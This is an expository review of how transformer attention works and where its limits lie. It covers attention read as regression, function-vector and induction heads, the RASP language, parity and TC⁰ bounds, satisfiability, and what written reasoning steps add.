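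Softmax attention is a form of regression because its output is the constant c that minimises the weighted squared error. Here that error is 0.047 × (2 − c)² + 0.953 × (4 − c)², which is lowest at c = 3.9. For the fit to be local in the usual sense, the weights should depend only on the distance between query and key. They do if the model rescales all queries and keys to the same length, as some models do to make training more stable.

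The framework also explains why linear attention recalls poorly. Linear attention doesn't correct for correlations between keys, so it gives the exact least-squares answer only when the keys are at right angles to each other and have length 1. In a test on synthetic sequences whose behaviour changed partway through, linear attention did worst, and local linear attention adapted better than ordinary softmax attention. *Local Linear Attention* (2025) develops the local linear version further.

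But the layers in that test had no learned parameters. Like the Bayesian reading of attention weights, the framework fits untrained models, so it can't show what a head has learned in training. The data for the regression are keys and values, which need not be the inputs and answers of a task. If a head's keys encode position and its values encode punctuation, the head fits a function from position to punctuation. The framework is most useful for designing layers, the use that Wang, Shi and Fox propose.

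### Heads that carry the task

The correct completion of "hot: cold, big: small, fast:" is "slow", which no average of "cold" and "small" gives. The model already learned in training that "slow" is the opposite of "fast", so the examples only have to identify the task. Shen and colleagues suggest that language models may often work this way.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found a mechanism that fits this suggestion. They averaged the outputs of certain attention heads over many prompts for one task, then summed the averages to get a function vector. When they added this vector to the residual stream on an unrelated prompt, the model performed the task without any examples. The vector often contains information about the kind of answer required, but this information alone was not enough to reconstruct the vector.

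To find the heads, researchers take prompts for a task and shuffle the answers, so that the examples no longer show a rule. They then replace one head's output with its average from intact prompts and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes. The heads with the largest effects are called function-vector heads.

Function vectors are hard to reconcile with the simplest gradient account. In that account, a head that has fitted w = 1 writes 3 for a query of 3 and 5 for a query of 5, so averaging its output over many queries would destroy the information needed to answer a new one. A function vector is such an average, yet it still makes the model perform the task, so its heads must be writing something that doesn't depend on the query. Later layers then have to apply the task to the new input. A model could still use gradient descent to work out what the task is, but the function-vector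 experiments can be explained without it.

The method works better in some models and at some token positions than others. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted function vectors from Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, using 16 to 80 heads. The vectors worked mostly when taken from the colon just before an answer, and the researchers could not get them to trigger tasks in Gemma 3 at all. Other researchers extract a similar "task vector" from the residual stream without choosing any heads. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that this kind of vector therefore doesn't indicate which heads matter.

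### Which heads matter when removed?

Olsson and colleagues credited induction heads with making later tokens easier to predict. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested whether these heads also matter for learning a task from examples. The study compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

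Induction heads and function-vector heads did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the rest. But function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads, and induction heads had similarly high function-vector scores. Removing the strongest induction heads could therefore also remove some heads that carry function vectors.

To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt removed up to 20% of a model's heads in order of their score for one kind, while keeping the top 2% for the other. They tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads reduced it substantially, and the gap between the two effects grew with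 model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind reduced accuracy by about the same amount.

Olsson and colleagues' measure gave the opposite result. In models with 345 million parameters or more, predictions late in a text depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, although the difference was smaller in larger models.

The comparison gives function-vector heads an advantage, because the researchers chose them for their effect on answers to prompts with examples, but chose induction heads for where they attend in random text. Using separate tasks to choose and test the heads reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it, because the tasks are still similar. The advantage doesn't affect the finding that induction heads mattered no more than random ones.

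Removing induction heads could still understate their contribution, because other heads may do the same work. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing the five strongest induction heads eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of a model's gain from seeing a random block of tokens a second time, depending on the model. The smallest losses were in two of the larger models, GPT-2-medium and GPT-2-large. In Pythia-2.8B, removing a connected group of 443 heads eliminated 97.1% of the gain, so copying seems to involve many more heads than the five strongest induction heads.

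*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeated the comparison in three models: an ordinary one, one that gained layers during training, and one that reuses its layers. Function-vector heads again mattered more for tasks with examples, and induction heads mattered more for benefiting from a longer context. But for both abilities, the grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did. So how much each kind of head contributes depends on how the model was built as well as on its size.

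### Do induction heads turn into function-vector heads?

In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found strong induction heads after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads only after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started with high induction scores, which then fell. No function-vector head became an induction head. Accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt began to rise when induction heads appeared and kept rising afterwards.

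Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the more general one. They also consider whether these heads do both jobs, and whether their induction scores fall only because the heads attend to more kinds of things. They think this less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurt performance a lot.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) provides evidence on whether the early stage is necessary by studying HAPAX, a model whose training discouraged copying. HAPAX still developed function-vector heads, and these heads mattered for tasks whose answers can't be copied from the prompt. Function-vector heads can therefore develop without strong pressure to copy, although HAPAX may have learned some induction anyway.

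Removing the top two previous-token heads reduced the accuracy of the ordinary model in that study almost to zero. HAPAX lost accuracy more gradually as the researchers removed such heads. The ordinary model may have depended on these heads because a head can't learn from an example until an earlier layer has connected the input with its answer.

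## What can attention not compute in one pass?

The accounts so far describe what trained models do with attention. Theorists have also asked what attention could compute if the weights were chosen freely, and which tasks no choice of weights would solve. They treat the transformer as a computer with a fixed number of steps, one per layer, however long the text is.

### A program for attention

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Every variable holds one value per position. Ordinary arithmetic works on each position separately, like an MLP layer. RASP splits attention into two operations. "Select" determines which positions attend to which, and "aggregate" averages the values at the selected positions.

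Their program for reversing a text, written out in small steps, looks like this. The variable "first" is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere, and positions are numbered from 0.

| Line | Part of the transformer | Result for "hey" |
|---|---|---|
| share = aggregate(select all, first) | first attention layer | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| length = 1 / share | MLP | 3, 3, 3 |
| target = length − position − 1 | MLP | 2, 1, 0 |
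| flip = select(position = target) | second attention layer (weights) | each position selects its opposite |
| reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens) | second attention layer (output) | y, e, h |

The program needs two attention layers because the model must compute the text's length before it can locate each position's opposite. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the predicted size, with one head per layer, to reverse texts, and they reached 99.9% accuracy. With one layer, accuracy fell to 23.1%, or 41.2% if that layer had two heads. In a trained two-layer model, the second head's attention matched "flip", but the first head favoured the last position instead of attending to all positions equally, so it had apparently learned another way to find the length.

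A RASP program shows that a certain number of layers is enough, but a model may need fewer. The program for sorting tokens uses two layers, yet one-layer models did just as well. They seem to have counted how often each token occurred, which works when there are few different tokens.

RASP also simplifies attention. Whether one position selects another depends only on that pair, so a program can't express "attend to the best match", and Weiss and colleagues had to add an operation for this in one bracket-matching task. *Tracr* (2023) compiles RASP programs into transformer weights.

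### Why one layer struggles with induction

The induction circuit described earlier also uses two layers. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved that a single layer could do the same job only if its size grew in proportion to the length of the text. They define size as the number of heads, times the numbers per vector, times the bits per number. With two layers, the number of heads and the numbers per vector can stay fixed, and only the bits per number have to grow with the logarithm of the text's length.

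Their proof turns the layer into a message between two people. Alice has a list of bits, and Bob wants one of them. If only Alice can send a message, she has to send as many bits as the list contains, because she doesn't know which one Bob wants. Now let Alice's bits alternate with markers that Bob chooses. If her bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and he wants the third, the text is

0 **1** 0 **0** ? **1** 0 **1** ?

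with Alice's bits in bold. Induction at the final "?" finds the earlier "?" and outputs the token after it, which is the bit Bob wants.

In a single layer, the key and value at each position depend only on the token there and its place in the text. Alice can therefore calculate her tokens' share of the softmax without knowing Bob's markers. For each head, she sends the weighted average of her tokens' values and the sum of their exponentiated scores. Bob combines these with his tokens' share to compute the layer's output. The length of Alice's message is roughly the size of the layer. Because the message must carry the whole list, the layer must grow with the list.

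This argument fails for a second layer. By then, a previous-token head has copied Bob's "?" into the vector at Alice's next bit, so she can no longer calculate the keys at her own positions.

The theorem is not very restrictive in practice. A layer with 8 heads, vectors of 512 numbers and 16 bits per number has a size of 65,536, so the theorem doesn't rule out induction over a few thousand tokens. Still, the one-layer models that Olsson and colleagues trained never formed induction heads, which suggests that training fails to produce induction at lengths well below those the theorem rules out.

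Some harder versions of the task need more depth. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) studies "k-hop" induction, which repeats the lookup from where the last one ended. In "baebcabebdea", one hop from the final "a" gives "b", and a second hop, from that "b", gives "c". *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are still enough for another harder version, which matches the last k tokens instead of only the last one, for any k.

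### Counting ones in a long text

Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even number of ones. Changing any single bit changes the answer, which makes the task hard for an operation that averages. Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that, in a transformer with fixed weights, changing one earlier token affects the final vector by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the length of the text.

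The reason is that a fixed set of weights keeps attention scores within some range, say from −A to A. No position can then get more attention than

e²ᴬ / (n − 1)

With A = 3 and 100,001 tokens, the limit is about 0.4%. Later layers must produce opposite outputs from two nearly identical vectors, and the model's parity predictions approach chance as texts get longer.

If A is 10, however, the formula allows a single position to take most of the attention until the text approaches 485 million tokens. Hahn points out that for any maximum length, some transformer can compute parity perfectly up to that length. His result for softmax attention limits how confident the predictions can be, but leaves open whether the right answer could always stay slightly more probable than the wrong one. For hard attention, where each head attends to only one position, he proved the stronger result that no transformer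 can compute parity for all lengths.

Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey of expressivity theorems, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), notes that layer normalisation, the rescaling step in real transformers, can drastically change what a model can express.

### Circuits of fixed depth

A more general limit comes from the theory of circuits, which here means networks of gates that each output 0 or 1. A problem belongs to the class TC⁰ if circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve it for every input length, using a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with that length. Each gate may test whether at least or at most k of its inputs are 1.

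Parity is in TC⁰. For each odd number k, one gate tests whether the input has at least k ones, another tests whether it has at most k, and a third checks that both tests passed. A final gate outputs 1 if both tests passed for any odd k. The circuit has three layers of gates for any number of input bits.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ in one pass. TC⁰ is the class of problems solvable by threshold circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size. The theorem assumes that the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, which is enough to store a position number but not the whole text. An attention layer mainly averages many numbers at once, and threshold gates can do this in a fixed number of layers, so a fixed number of attention layers also gives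 a circuit of fixed depth.

Later work ruled out some possible ways around the theorem. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to much higher precision than any real model uses. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that adding filler tokens and widening the vectors doesn't overcome the limit either, as long as the growth is only polynomial. If precision is constant, the limit drops to AC⁰, a weaker class whose gates can't count. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) notes that AC⁰ doesn't contain parity.

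### Constraint problems

Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the standard problem of meeting several hard constraints at once. A formula lists clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the task is to decide whether each variable can be set to true or false so that every clause is true.

SAT is NP-complete, which means every problem whose solutions are quick to check can be translated into it. A one-pass transformer that solved every SAT formula would therefore put all those problems in TC⁰. Hardly anyone expects this, since it would imply P equals NP.

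The limit probably also applies to Horn formulas, which are much easier to solve. They consist of facts ("a is true"), rules ("if a and b, then c") and prohibitions ("c and d can't both be true"). An ordinary program solves them quickly by applying the rules until nothing new follows. But Horn satisfiability is complete for P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, so if a transformer could solve every Horn formula in one pass, TC⁰ would equal P. Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether the two classes are equal as an open question in August 2026, although most researchers believe they differ.

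Checking a proposed solution is much easier, because each clause can be checked separately. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) showed that one attention head can test all clauses of a formula against a partial solution at once. A head followed by an MLP layer can also carry out one round of deduction, filling in every variable whose value a clause now forces. A single pass can carry out only a fixed number of these rounds, but a Horn formula may need one for each variable.

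These theorems concern every formula and sufficiently long inputs, so they have almost no bearing on tasks with a handful of constraints, such as finding a rhyme that also makes sense or a sport that fits LeBron James. If the separations most researchers believe in hold, the theorems do rule out the strongest version of the settling account, in which one pass finds a state that meets all constraints whenever such a state exists.

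### What written steps add

When a model writes an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the input for the next pass, so information that has already gone through every layer can go through them all again. The total number of computation steps therefore grows with the length of the written reasoning, often called a chain of thought, even though the number of layers stays fixed.

How much writing intermediate tokens helps a transformer depends on how many it can write. Kolaitis and Sengupta list the main results for models with logarithmic precision. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model can solve only problems in TC⁰. If the number can grow polynomially, an idealised transformer, whose heads average equally over the highest-scoring positions, can solve exactly the problems in P, including Horn satisfiability. General SAT would still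 need more than polynomially many steps unless P equals NP.

Pan and colleagues built a transformer with seven layers and five heads that solves SAT formulas with three variables per clause. It guesses a variable's value, writes down what follows, and goes back when it finds a contradiction. For 20 variables, it is guaranteed to take at most about 42 million steps. On the formulas they tested, the number of steps stayed below a curve that reaches about 485 at 20 variables, and the model got every formula right.

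### Models with and without their steps

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, compared the two conditions on a task that resembles tracking an object through a series of rotations. The object has 60 possible orientations, and the order of the rotations matters. Under the usual assumptions about circuits, no fixed-depth pass can do much better than guessing on a long enough series.

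Small transformers that wrote the orientation after every rotation were right every time, on series of up to 128 rotations. Models trained to answer directly could follow only the beginning of a long series, and deeper models got further:

| Layers | Rotations tracked without written steps |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 |
| 4 | about 30 |
| 8 | about 110 |

The models performed at chance on the series tested when they wrote only every second orientation, or fewer. This comparison is good evidence for the depth limit because the researchers trained the direct-answer models for that purpose and gave them the correct orientation at every position during training.

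The test of larger models is harder to interpret. Qwen3-32B solved 62% of four-rotation problems with its reasoning, and at most 3% when filler replaced the reasoning. But a two-layer model can track eight rotations, so four should not be too many for a large one. Without reasoning, Qwen3 models did equally badly on two versions of the task that fixed-depth circuits can solve. Their failure therefore reflects what they had learned to do in one pass and doesn't establish a limit on what one pass can compute.

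Replacing the reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on mathematics problems from the AIME 2024 competition by 82 percentage points. With only the first half of the reasoning, the model answered 33% correctly, and the answer already appeared in that half for 38% of the problems. Shuffling the sentences made almost no difference, but shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy as much as deleting all the reasoning. The last pass seems mainly to find and copy an answer already written down, which attention heads do well.

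Direct tests on satisfiability support the same conclusion but are less controlled. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of formulas that differed by one small edit, only one of which had a solution. A model had to judge both formulas correctly, so random guessing would score 25%. With 25 variables, GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, scored 79%, while models without special training in reasoning typically scored below 20%. With 50 variables, GPT-5 fell to 35%, and most of its runs timed out. These scores don't isolate the effect of written steps, because the models also differ in other ways and the prompt asked all of them to work step by step.

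Another option is to have a separate program do the search. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) trained language models to translate logic puzzles for a constraint solver and call it over several turns, which substantially improved the models' results. The model has to state the constraints correctly, and the solver finds the values that satisfy them.

### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

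*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) acknowledges that its constructions don't show that transformers can learn to use written steps well. The limits do apply to trained transformers, because training can't find weights that compute a function if no such weights exist.

He and colleagues found a clear case where training failed to find a solution that exists. One of their rotation tasks can be solved at any length by a model of fixed depth, but models trained without written steps got only a quarter of the answers right at 128 rotations. A model would get the same score by counting how often each rotation occurs, ignoring the order, and guessing among the four orientations that remain possible.

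Longer inputs often expose such shortcuts, because a method that works at the training lengths may fail beyond them. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) studies which algorithms transformers learn in a form that also works on longer inputs, using a restricted version of RASP adapted to models with a causal mask.

Pan and colleagues tested this for satisfiability by training small Llama-style models on written solutions to half a million formulas. On formulas with as many variables as in training, the models judged more than 99% correctly, even when those formulas were generated differently. Accuracy dropped sharply on formulas with more variables. A model trained on 6 to 10 variables was unreliable on larger formulas, although the hand-built transformer solved everything from 4 to 20 variables with a single set of weights. The architectures differ somewhat, so the trained models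 may not have had room for the same solution. Still, the results show that a model can write out correct steps at one size without having learned the general procedure.
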